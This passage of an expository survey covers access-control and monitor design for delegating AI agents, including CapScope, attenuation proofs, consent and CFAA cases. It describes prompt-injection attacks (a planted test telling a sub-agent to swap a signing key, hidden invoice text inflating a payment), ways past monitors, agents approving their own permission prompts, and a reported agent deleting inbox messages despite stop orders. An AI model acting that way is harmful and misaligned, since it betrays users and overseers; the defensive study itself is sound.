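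They recommend a different definition, simple safety, under which a system is unsafe if a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it at the start. Regaining an initial right after losing it no longer makes the system unsafe. Simple safety is also undecidable in general, because the Turing machine proof does not rely on a right being lost and regained.

For most purposes simple safety is the more natural definition, but it can miss cases where someone regains a revoked right. Suppose the company deletes Mara's right to pay but forgets that she is still a deputy. The agent can run share_work to let her prepare payments, and she can then use cover_absence to regain the right to pay. She already had that right in the morning's matrix, so this doesn't violate simple safety when measured from there. To find out whether the revocation will last, an analyst has to start from the matrix just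 after it.

The definitions also treat temporary rights differently. HRU counts a right as leaked even if the command that enters it also deletes it before finishing, since a program might use the right in between. Simple safety ignores such a right, because Tripunitara and Li treat each command as one indivisible step. If a monitor grants the sub-agent a right for a single payment and removes it within the same command, the matrix is the same before and after, although money has left the account. The model would show the payment only if it included a lasting record of it.

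### The take-grant model

Also in 1976, as the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* relates, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size. Theirs is the take-grant model, which represents permissions as a graph with an arrow for each right. Instead of letting designers write their own commands, it has four fixed rules:

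- Take: a principal with the take right over a node can copy any right that node holds.
- Grant: a principal with the grant right over a node can give it any right the principal holds.
- Create: a principal can create a new node and hold rights over it.
- Remove: a principal can delete its own rights over a node.

Suppose Mara can pay from the account and holds the take right over the agent, so that she can take over its work. The graph has two arrows:

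Mara —pay→ account

Mara —take→ agent

It looks as if rights can travel only from the agent to Mara. But if both cooperate, the agent can obtain her right to pay in four steps:

1. The agent creates a sub-agent and holds take and grant over it (agent —take, grant→ sub-agent).
2. Mara takes from the agent its grant right over the sub-agent (Mara —grant→ sub-agent).
3. Mara grants the sub-agent her right to pay (sub-agent —pay→ account).
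4. The agent takes that right from the sub-agent (agent —pay→ account).

A grant arrow can work backwards in a similar way. A principal can therefore obtain a right only if a chain of take and grant arrows, pointing in any direction, joins it to someone who holds that right. If every node on the chain can act, the chain is also sufficient. Looking for a chain takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The search can ignore future sub-agents because they connect to the rest of the graph only through existing nodes. Passive nodes such as files make the direction of the arrows matter again, so the test is more complicated but still runs in linear time.

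The fixed rules make the test fast but imprecise. They can't require the company's approval for a delegation or limit payments to €10,000, and the test assumes that everyone cooperates, so it reports some transfers as possible that a real system would block. In *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework*, Garrison, Lee and Hinrichs (2013) take the contrast between HRU and take-grant as evidence that the most capable system is not always the right choice.

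### Fixing which roles may grow or shrink

A company that delegates to outside agents controls its own permissions but not theirs. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, analyse this situation for trust management, a form of access control in which many principals issue policy statements and can delegate decisions to one another. Each principal defines its own roles, and a role is a set of principals. For the invoices, the statements might be:

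- Company.payer ← Mara (Mara may pay).
- Company.payer ← Mara.helper (anyone Mara names as a helper may pay).
- Mara.helper ← Agent (Mara names the agent).

The analyst then marks some roles as growth-restricted, meaning nobody can add statements that define them, and some as shrink-restricted, meaning nobody can remove the statements that define them. The company can treat its own roles as fixed if it promises to repeat the analysis before changing them. Roles that outsiders define stay unrestricted.

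If Mara.helper can grow, Mara can add the sub-agent and so let it pay. If neither Mara.helper nor Company.payer can grow, the sub-agent can never become a payer under these statements. Adding a statement never removes anyone from a role, so the analyst doesn't have to try every sequence of changes. If the sub-agent can't pay once all permitted additions have been made, it can't pay in any reachable state. Likewise, anyone who can still pay once all permitted removals have been made can pay in every reachable state.

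Li and colleagues show that several questions can be answered in polynomial time, including whether a given principal could gain access, whether it will always keep access, and whether the system could reach a state in which nobody has access.

Containment is harder. It asks, for example, whether everyone who can pay will always be an employee. Adding statements can enlarge both groups, so looking only at the largest or smallest state does not settle the matter. The cost depends on which statements the language allows:

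| Statements allowed | Cost of deciding containment |
|---|---|
| Name a member, or include another role | Polynomial time |
| The same, plus the overlap of two roles | coNP-complete |
| The same basic statements, plus everyone named by any member of a role | PSPACE-complete |
| All of these | Decidable, but a counterexample may be exponentially large |

A coNP-complete problem has counterexamples that a program can check quickly, but ruling them all out may take exponential time.

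Like fixed permissions, these restrictions are assumptions, but the analyst can make them one role at a time. If the company might withdraw Mara's authority during the task, Company.payer should not be shrink-restricted. The guarantee that the sub-agent can't pay still holds without that restriction, because in these languages a removal never gives anyone a right.

### When a rule requires that a right be absent

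Under some rules, removing a permission can allow new access. To prevent fraud, for example, an organisation may forbid anyone to both prepare and authorise paycheques. Someone who gives up the role of preparer may then become an authoriser.

*Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studies rules of this kind in Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard published by the American National Standards Institute. NGAC represents users, resources and their attributes as a graph, and a user has access to a resource when a path leads from the user through those attributes to the resource. Commands add or remove parts of the graph, and a command can require that a particular link be absent. The system is safe if no sequence of commands creates access that did not exist at the start.

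Tan and colleagues assume that the possible users, attributes and resources are finite in number and that each command performs one operation. Deciding safety is then coNP-complete. They show that it is hard by turning a well-known colouring problem into a search for an access path. At each point in a network, the path must use a red, green or blue link, and the commands prevent neighbouring points from using the same colour. The user can gain access only if the whole network has a valid colouring.

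The algorithm first collects every link that could ever exist, then looks for an access path in each largest possible combination of links that can exist together. It assumes that administrators can always remove any user, attribute, resource or link. With *n* possible links, there are at most 3^(*n*/3) combinations, or fewer than 1.45^*n*, compared with 2^*n* for a search through every subset.

Ordinary organisations can come close to the worst case. If each of 40 users must be a teacher, a student or a member of staff, and can't be two of these at once, there are 3⁴⁰ (about 10¹⁹) combinations. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the algorithm on real or synthetic data, so it isn't clear how often analysts would face so many combinations. But the example shows that rules meant to prevent abuse can make safety harder to check.

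### Proving one system safe

HRU's result shows that no single procedure can decide safety for every system, but someone can still prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared this to the grammars of programming languages. No procedure can determine for every grammar whether it allows a sentence with two readings, but people can write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it allows no such sentence.

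For example, suppose that under the repaired payment rules Mara and the agent can pay at the start, only Mara is a deputy, and a further command lets the agent create any number of sub-agents. Infinitely many matrices are then reachable, so checking them one by one would never end. But only cover_absence can grant the right to pay, and it works only for a deputy. No command creates another deputy, and new sub-agents start without rights. By induction, nobody except Mara and the agent can ever hold the right to pay.

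*Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) follows a computer security textbook in calling the HRU construction deliberately artificial. No company would arrange its permissions to imitate a Turing machine. That is a good reason not to conclude from the theorem that safety is undecidable in every real system. Real systems can still be hard to analyse, though, and the hard cases in NGAC come from everyday roles.

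*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict whether an agent connected to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. This is a different undecidability result, about what agents do rather than what they are permitted to do. The invoice proof does not need this prediction, because it already allows for any proposal. The result matters more when an agent may run arbitrary code, since a monitor would then have to work out what each program does.

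### Choosing rules that someone can check

The simplest way to make safety decidable is to stop agents from changing the rules. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, propose this for dataspaces, where organisations exchange data under machine-readable agreements. An agent may draft a policy, but the system publishes it only with a person's approval, which the agent can't produce. No sequence of agent actions alone can change the stored policy, so an agent can't give itself a right that the policy doesn't contain. Lee and Lee call this result shallow by design, since it avoids undecidability by taking away the agent's power to publish.

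Agents can still influence what people approve. Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to an agreement, and 75 of them changed what it permitted or required. Six of these only reclassified a data field, which widened access without altering the policy text, so a tool that compared policy texts passed all six. Lee and Lee's proof therefore covers who can publish a policy, but the policy's safety depends on the reviewer.

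Requiring approval for every change would also slow the invoice task, since the agent could not hand work to a sub-agent without asking someone. A better compromise is to allow delegation through a few fixed commands and prove a property of those commands, as in the example with deputies. Attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may be narrower than its source but never wider, suits such proofs. Unusual requests then have to go to a person. The company also has to repeat the proof whenever it adds a command, since share_work did no harm until the company added cover_absence.

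## Keeping delegated authority within its source

A monitor can enforce attenuation by computing a recipient's permissions as the intersection of those the delegator holds and those it asks to delegate. Suppose an agent may pay invoices 1 to 12 and asks the monitor to let a sub-agent pay invoices 7 to 14. The sub-agent can then pay only invoices 7 to 12, so the mistaken inclusion of 13 and 14 gives it no extra authority.

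### Intersecting scopes

Muruaga describes what a principal may do by a scope with four parts: the resources *R* it may use, the types of action *A* it may take, the classes of data *D* it may handle, and the forbidden pairs of action types *X*. When one principal delegates to another, the monitor combines the giver's scope with a scope written for the recipient's role:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

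The first three parts list permissions, so the recipient gets only those that appear in both scopes. The last part lists prohibitions, so the recipient is bound by every one that appears in either scope.

We can show by induction that authority can't grow along a chain of delegations. Let *S*₀ be the scope of the person who starts the task and *S*ᵢ the scope after *i* handovers.

1. With no handovers the scope is *S*₀, which allows nothing beyond itself.
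2. Suppose *S*ᵢ allows nothing that *S*₀ forbids.
3. The next scope combines *S*ᵢ with a role's scope. An intersection is never larger than either of its sets and a union is never smaller, so the next scope allows nothing that *S*ᵢ forbids.
4. Therefore it allows nothing that *S*₀ forbids.

The proof works for a chain of any length. It also works when a role's scope is far too broad, because the intersection can only remove permissions.

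The monitor must be able to compare scopes. Ibrahim and Li point out that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes, which depends on the domain. A program can tell that invoices 7 to 12 are a subset of 1 to 12, but it can't tell whether "settle routine bills" is narrower than "pay suppliers" unless someone has defined both. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, avoid this difficulty for coding agents by writing permissions as folder paths and the opening words of commands. Their system, CapScope, can check that a file lies inside a folder. It drops a request that is too wide instead of trimming it. If the giver can delegate only one folder, a sub-agent that asks to write to the whole project gets nothing from that request.

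The induction compares each scope with the giver's scope at handover. If the company later lowers Mara's limit, a sub-agent's stored scope may then be wider than hers. In Ibrahim and Li's design, the monitor instead looks for the whole chain at every request. The chain must lead back to a user who has access to the resource, and the agent must be working in a context that covers that resource. A change anywhere on the chain therefore affects the next decision.

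### Budgets along a chain

A list of resources stays the same when an agent uses it, but a budget shrinks. Muruaga gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could cause, called its blast radius. In the paper's illustrative scores, a shared team document has 0.40 and a customer record 0.72. Each principal *p*ᵢ on the chain has a ceiling and a running total of what has already been used, and it can reach these resources:

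reach(*p*ᵢ) = { *r* in *R*(*p*ᵢ) : score(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*p*ᵢ) − used(*p*ᵢ) }

The Blast Radius Monotonicity theorem states that reach(*p*ᵢ) is always contained in reach(*p*ᵢ₋₁), the set for the principal one step closer to the source. In the proof, *R* can only shrink because of the intersection. The remaining budget also never grows from one principal to the next, because the rules only let the ceiling fall and each recipient inherits the giver's running total as a minimum. The giver can therefore reach every resource that the recipient can.

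If sub-agents did not inherit the total already used, an agent could exceed its budget by delegating. Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.5, leaving 0.5, which is enough for the team document but not for the customer record. It creates a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.8. If the sub-agent's total starts at zero, it has 0.8 left and can reach the customer record. If it inherits the 0.5, it has 0.3 left and can reach neither.

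After copying the agent's total to the sub-agent at the handover, the monitor also has to add the agent's later use to the sub-agent's total. Otherwise the agent's total can overtake the sub-agent's, and the inequality in the proof then fails.

The theorem allows the ceiling to stay the same at every handover, so the last sub-agent in a long chain may be able to do as much damage as the first agent. Muruaga's default setting multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover. The reference implementation gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight handovers.

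### Two sub-agents with one budget

Suppose Mara sets a spending limit of €10,000 and the agent gives two sub-agents limits of €6,000 each. Each sub-agent's limit is below €10,000, so each delegation satisfies attenuation, but together the sub-agents can spend €12,000, which is more than Mara allowed.

Muruaga's theorem does not rule this out, even with euros in place of damage scores. It concerns a single chain, in which each principal received its authority from the one before. Here there are two chains, each running from Mara through the agent to one of the sub-agents. On both chains the limits fall from €10,000 to €6,000 and nobody has spent anything yet, so all the premises hold. When the first sub-agent spends its €6,000, no premise requires the monitor to raise the second one's total, because the first is not on the second's chain. The second can then spend €6,000 too, which puts the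 company €2,000 over its limit even though the theorem holds for each chain. An implementation could prevent this by keeping one running total for the whole session, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

There are two simple fixes. The monitor can subtract each handover from what the agent has left, so an agent that has given €6,000 to one sub-agent can give at most €4,000 to the other. Each sub-agent can then pay without consulting a shared total, but any money it doesn't need sits idle unless the monitor returns it. Or the monitor can leave both limits at €6,000 and also check every payment against the common total. This is more flexible, but the first sub-agent may spend money before the second can use it. As with the two purchasing agents, the monitor has to check and reserve each amount in one indivisible step.

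Attenuation also allows a recipient to have as much authority as the giver, and some products grant that much. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, tested 13 configurations of three coding agents against 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. They scored each participant 1 for an outcome it could bring about alone, ½ if it needed one other participant, and so on, then averaged the scores. In the "Full Access" mode of OpenAI's Codex, the main assistant and any assistant it started both scored 1.000, the maximum. Chen and colleagues call this replication, because each new agent independently holds the same authority. In Gemini CLI's default mode, the main assistant scored 0.527 and one kind of sub-agent, the investigator, scored 0.115.

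### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

An agent can also change while it holds a grant. It may save new instructions to its memory, gain a tool, or move from drafting messages to sending them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* models this with a grant that fixes three things when the user issues it:

- **A ceiling, *B*.** This is the largest set of effects the grant can ever permit.
- **An initial active authority.** This is the part of *B* that the agent may use at the start.
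- **A transition envelope.** This lists the kinds of change to the agent or its situation that the grant survives.

During the task the system can propose a new active authority. The monitor intersects the proposal with the ceiling:

*P*(active) = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*

A proposal that only removes permissions can take effect without evidence, but one that adds any permission needs the evidence specified in the grant, such as a record of payments made without errors.

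The monitor checks the envelope separately from the ceiling. Suppose the company switches the agent to another provider's language model, and the envelope doesn't include that change. The monitor suspends the grant before the next payment, even though the agent could still pay only the same invoices. If a change inside the envelope leads to a proposal that exceeds the ceiling, the monitor trims the proposal and the grant continues. The envelope stays fixed for the life of the grant because the monitor compares it with every change since the start. If the envelope could shrink, a change that was acceptable at nine o'clock could invalidate the grant at ten.

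The paper's non-amplification theorem states that every protected effect lies within a ceiling that a user issued. For a single action, the proof is a chain of inclusions:

effects of the action ⊆ effects requested ⊆ *P*(active) ⊆ *B*

The monitor's check enforces the second inclusion, and the third follows from the intersection. Attenuation extends the result to sub-agents. The theorem also assumes that the monitor checks every action (complete mediation) and that the agent can't alter the monitor. In the detailed version, the monitor must find a single grant that permits each action, so two narrow grants can't be combined to permit an action that neither allows.

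The first inclusion is the hardest to guarantee because the monitor needs complete information about what an action might do. The paper constructs an example in which that information is incomplete. A coding agent may run tests on its own machine but may not use the network. The software around the agent then loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. When the agent requests a test run and directs its output to the new tool, the monitor detects only a local test and allows it, but the results leave the machine. The agent can repeat this any number of times, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly each time.

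Evidence from the agent can't raise *B* because it affects only the proposal. The proposal's intersection with *B* lies within *B*, however large the proposal is. The proof doesn't use the rule for judging evidence, so the theorem holds even if an attacker controls all the evidence.

For the same reason, the guarantee may be no stronger than the ceiling. Suppose the agent starts with payments under €500 and gains access to larger ones after ten correct payments. A hijacked agent could pay ten small invoices correctly and then misuse the larger limit. The early restriction gives no lasting protection against an attacker, although it still limits the damage from ordinary mistakes. Letting unused permissions lapse doesn't tighten the guarantee, because the agent can earn them again. A tighter guarantee needs a condition that the agent can't satisfy on its own, such as Mara's signature.

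Like Muruaga's theorem, this one doesn't prevent the sub-agents from overspending together. It limits which effects may occur but not their total, so every payment in the €12,000 may be of a permitted kind. The paper has no experiments, so it isn't known how often real agents would cross their envelopes or how disruptive the interruptions would be.

### Fixing authority early or adjusting it

A ceiling protects the company only if an attacker can't influence how it is set. CapScope therefore sets it before the agents read anything untrusted. In a separate call, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns the prediction into a ceiling and freezes it. Each sub-agent is then limited to part of what the ceiling allows.

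Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted a test that prints instructions, apparently from the build system, to replace a signing key with one the attacker knows. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the instructions and may try to follow them, but it isn't allowed to write to source files, so the monitor blocks the edit.

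The CapScope evaluation used five small Python repair tasks, with malicious instructions placed in five kinds of location. Each setting had 75 runs, all with the same language model.

| Setting | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has full access | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One general list of forbidden operations | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
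| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The system in the third row also generates its policy before any agent reads the malicious text, but almost half the attacks succeeded. Most of the improvement came with the separate permissions, so fixing authority early seems to work best when combined with attenuation. Agents spent part of the extra time retrying actions that the monitor had blocked.

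CaMeL, which Bouras and colleagues compare with their own system, also limits what untrusted text can influence. It uses two language models and a special interpreter to separate a program's steps from the data it handles. Its tests cover web and email agents rather than coding agents.

The drawback of setting a ceiling early is that someone has to predict correctly which permissions the task will need. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the prediction left out permission to edit the source code, so the agents couldn't finish. CapScope can ask the user to approve a missing permission, but the experiment had this feature switched off. Larger tasks involve more to predict, and a company may be tempted to avoid interruptions by setting a generous ceiling, which weakens the protection.

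Other designs let authority change during a task. In Progent, for example, a language model writes an initial policy and can propose updates, though expansions need approval. The result proved for Progent concerns one agent over time, whereas Blast Radius Monotonicity compares principals along a delegation chain, so a system could satisfy either one without the other.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) draws on organisational theory to argue that no single structure suits every task. A stable environment may allow rigid checks at fixed points, but an uncertain one needs oversight that can change, with people stepping in when a problem arises.

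*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) turns a similar idea into a permission system. A principal sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and within that ceiling the system grants only as much authority as current evidence supports. The evidence must be valid and applicable. For example, tests may show that a trading agent performs well in calm markets. After a severe disruption, the tests remain valid but no longer apply, so the system may lower the agent's limits or restrict it to recommending trades. The agent can regain its authority when conditions recover. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, so its value in other settings is unproven.

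If a task needs a permission above the ceiling, CapScope and Shajari's system both need a new decision from a person. They differ when the agent lacks a permission that is below the ceiling. With CapScope, the work has to go to a sub-agent that has the permission. In two failed repairs, the agent running the tests had found the correct edit, but the edit was never passed to the agent that could make it. An adjustable system such as Shajari's can widen the agent's authority so that it can continue. However, anyone who can influence the evidence can then influence the agent's authority, up to the ceiling.

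Adjusting authority has a clearer advantage when authority should fall, because a fixed ceiling can't be lowered after a market disruption or a newly discovered fault. For the invoices, a sensible combination would fix the ceiling before the agent opens any of them, let the system lower authority automatically, and require evidence from outside the agent to restore it. An attacker might still trigger a reduction and stop the work, but couldn't cause a payment above the ceiling.

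### Valid authority used for the wrong purpose

An agent can still misuse the authority it has left after attenuation. For example, an approved supplier that can't make payments from the company's account can send an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay €5,000 instead of €500. If the agent complies, the payment goes to an approved supplier and is within the limit, but the supplier has used authority it never held. This is the confused deputy problem, where a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy.

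An old remedy is the capability, an unforgeable token that combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. If Mara gave the agent a token for paying €500 to this supplier for this invoice, the hidden text couldn't change the amount. CapScope's permissions don't combine name and right in this way, because the language model still chooses file names and the monitor only checks whether they fall within the agent's scope.

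The remaining attacks on CapScope depended on this freedom. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways these attacks can happen. A sub-agent may have wider access than its job needs, such as a whole folder instead of one file. Malicious text may also influence the job itself. For example, the sub-agent that runs the tests can report the note about the signing key as ordinary information, and the main agent may then ask the editing sub-agent to make the change, without any agent exceeding its scope.

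Dividing permissions between agents doesn't prevent harmful combinations of those permissions either. If one sub-agent can read confidential files and another can send email, the main agent can pass the files' contents from the first to the second. The non-amplification theorem covers each effect separately, so it doesn't rule this out. Muruaga's list of forbidden pairs addresses this gap.

Muruaga tested the design on three public benchmarks of attacks on agents. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, a program checked whether the monitor would block each attacking tool. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the first legitimate one, assuming that the attacker already controlled the model.

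| Benchmark and attack | Success without the monitor | Success with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out (range over four domains) | 75–100% | 0% |
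| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros come mostly from the forbidden combinations, not attenuation. The direct-harm attacks need only one permitted action, so there is no combination to forbid, and most of them still worked. The stealthy attacks that got through used data-export tools that the test had misclassified as data-writing tools, so the forbidden pair for sending data out did not apply. On AgentDojo, attacks got through in 18 of 609 pairings of a task with an attack. In 14 of those 18, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task. When a user asks for a calendar entry, for example, a monitor that checks only the type of action can't distinguish the attacker's entry from the user's.

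The protection also made the agents less useful. In 949 pairings, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the experiment simulated a person's approval. When the monitor refused these actions, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% in the banking tasks, but by only 4 points in the travel tasks.

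Muruaga wrote the policies for each benchmark domain and designed the additional attacks, and the inserted calls didn't adapt when the monitor refused them. A determined attacker may therefore do better than these figures suggest. The simulated approvals also leave out the time people would need and the mistakes they would make.

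## What counts as consent, and who can give it

Attenuation lets someone pass on or narrow authority they already hold, but not create new authority. The ninth invoice is from the unapproved supplier, so it needs consent from someone else who has the authority to give it.

### A power to change what is permitted

Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar, distinguished several relations that people loosely call rights in "Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning" (1913). A person has a privilege to do something if she has no duty to refrain from it. She has a power if she can change somebody's duties or privileges by a voluntary act. Mara has the privilege of paying approved suppliers. If the company lets its purchasing manager approve new suppliers, the manager has a power. Mara and the agent must not pay the ninth invoice until the manager uses that power to approve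 the supplier.

Moral philosophers broadly agree that consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Heidi Hurd observed in "The Moral Magic of Consent" (1996) that it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. Philosophers disagree about what the consenting person has to do. Hurd holds that consent is a state of mind, while Tom Dougherty argued in "Yes Means Yes" (2015) that it requires communication. A monitor has to use Dougherty's standard, because it can record a click or a signature but not an intention. It will therefore accept a click that a manager made by accident and refuse a payment that she wanted but never approved.

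Let *P* again be the set of permitted actions, and let *W* be the set of pairs (*p*, *a*) such that principal *p* has the power to permit action *a*. When *p* consents to *a*, the monitor adds *a* to *P* if (*p*, *a*) is in *W*, and otherwise leaves *P* unchanged. A system that accepts consent during a task therefore has a changing authority state, and a proof that assumes fixed authority does not cover it.

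If *W* stays fixed and only consent can add to *P*, we can still prove by induction the weaker guarantee that every action that takes effect was either permitted at the start or made permissible by someone with the power to do so. If the payment also exceeds the agent's ceiling, the consent must create a new grant, since nothing can raise the ceiling of the old one.

### The conditions for valid consent

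Philosophers and lawyers usually set five conditions. The person must have standing, which means that the matter is hers to decide. She must have adequate information and act voluntarily, her consent must have a defined scope, and she must be able to withdraw it. A monitor can check part of each condition:

| Condition | What a monitor can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The approval came from an account that has the power to approve this payment | The right person was using the account, and the company gave the power to the right people |
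| Adequate information | The prompt showed the payee, the amount and the reason for asking | The person read and understood it |
| Voluntariness | Refusing took no more effort than accepting | Nobody put pressure on her |
| Defined scope | The payment falls within the recorded scope | The recorded scope matches what she had in mind |
| Withdrawal | A withdrawal reaches the monitor and blocks later requests | She knows that she can withdraw and feels free to do it |

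Standing is harder to check than it looks, because many assistants assume that everything they hear comes from one user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people become involved. One risk is that the assistant treats a third party's speech as its user's input. If a visitor to the purchasing manager's office says "yes, pay it", a voice assistant could record that as the manager's consent. A signed approval from her phone would be better evidence, although someone could still borrow the phone.

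Whether consent is voluntary depends heavily on how designers present the choice. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a study of consent for voice assistants, one expert objected that nudging bypasses a person's ability to decide rationally. Another warned that a nudge could lead someone to accept a dangerous add-on. Offering more choices does not always help. A third expert pointed out that companies have used long lists in cookie notices to discourage people from opting out.

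Scope and withdrawal are easier to build into software, but the Model Context Protocol leaves both to the application that runs the agent. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) note in *Options, Not Clicks* that the protocol's specification requires the user's explicit consent before any tool runs. The protocol has no mechanism for limiting that consent to particular inputs or revoking it later.

### Withdrawal works forwards

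Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful.

Suppose a customer gives a travel company's agent permission at nine o'clock to read her calendar, then withdraws her consent at ten. If the company relied only on her consent, the agent can't lawfully read the calendar after ten, though any reading it did before then remains lawful. Storing data also counts as processing it under the GDPR, so the company can't keep her calendar entries indefinitely on the basis of the withdrawn consent.

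The rule that withdrawing consent affects only later actions suits a monitor well. If withdrawal were retroactive, any past action could become unauthorised, and a monitor would have to predict every future change of mind to guarantee that an action would stay authorised.

Designers can directly test a system against the requirement that consent be easy to withdraw. If the customer consented with one tap on a prompt, she shouldn't have to search through three menus to withdraw it.

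### Instructions, silence and guesses

An instruction tells the agent what to do, but the person giving it may not have the power to permit it. Mara's request to pay twelve invoices covers the ninth, but it does not authorise that payment. Instructions can also fail to restrict an agent, because it may ignore one that never reaches the monitor. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

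Suppose the agent writes to the purchasing manager, "I will pay this at five unless you object." She may be on a flight, so her silence is not evidence that she agrees. The recitals of the GDPR rule out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent. A company may still decide that payments below €100 can go ahead after a day without objections. The permission then comes from the company's decision, and the agent can use it only if the manager has not objected.

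An agent's guess about what the user wants is harder to distinguish from consent, because it may be right. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) examines how people make permission decisions so that a system can make them on their behalf. Participants answered 20 permission questions, and in five of them the agent asked for data the task did not need. Good predictions could save people a lot of work, but correctly predicting that the manager would approve the supplier does not mean she has done so. Ronald Dworkin argued similarly in political philosophy in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

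The manager could, however, deliberately let a system approve suppliers by predicting her decisions. That choice is itself consent, and the system then acts on its predictions under authority she has delegated. She would be wise to set an upper limit on that authority, since she is accepting the system's mistakes in advance.

### When the agent can produce its own consent

Suppose the company wants a guarantee that the agent never pays an unapproved supplier without the purchasing manager's consent. The argument is short:

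1. The monitor releases such a payment only if it finds a consent record for it.
2. Only the manager can create a consent record.
3. Therefore the manager consented to every such payment.

If the agent can press the approval button, the second line is false. The monitor still does what the first line requires, and an auditor will find a record for every payment. But it follows only that either the manager or the agent approved each one. That doesn't rule out any payment, because the agent can approve whatever it proposes. McLean's System Z has the same defect, since each request brings about the permission it needs.

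The agent can approve a payment in the manager's place if it controls the screen on which the prompt appears, can use her logged-in session, or has access to her signing key. If the agent writes the description she reads, she may click the button herself but agree to something other than the payment that follows. Preventing this requires a technical link between the approval and the exact action.

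Agents that operate phones already answer permission prompts themselves. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tests whether better instructions would make them more careful. One version told the agent to identify its task and the permission requested, then deny the permission unless the task strictly needed it. This nearly eliminated unnecessary grants in all the models tested, but the agents also granted far fewer of the permissions that their tasks did need. Even with perfect judgement, such an agent would be deciding for the user, so its approval wouldn't show that the user had consented. A phone could leave the decision to the user by showing permission prompts on a part of the screen that the agent can't operate.

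### When the user consents and the service refuses

Some actions need consent from more than one principal. A shopper can decide who uses her account, while the shop decides who may use its website. Where both have a say, the agent may act only if

the user permits the action **and** the owner of the service permits it.

A monitor that records only the user's decisions can't establish the second part. US courts have considered what happens when the two disagree, mostly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation.

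The main precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together, and its users had voluntarily shared their login details. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could revoke Power Ventures' access regardless of the users' consent. Power Ventures' continued access after Facebook's cease-and-desist letter was therefore unauthorised.

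Amazon brought a similar claim against Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. The appeals court soon suspended the order (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026) and overturned it on 4 August.

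The August ruling depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the browser runs on the customer's machine and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the judges found that it is the customer who accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

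The court did not decide whether a user's consent outweighs a service's refusal, because it found that Perplexity was probably not the one entering Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with the website. The ruling was also preliminary and left open claims based on contract or other laws.

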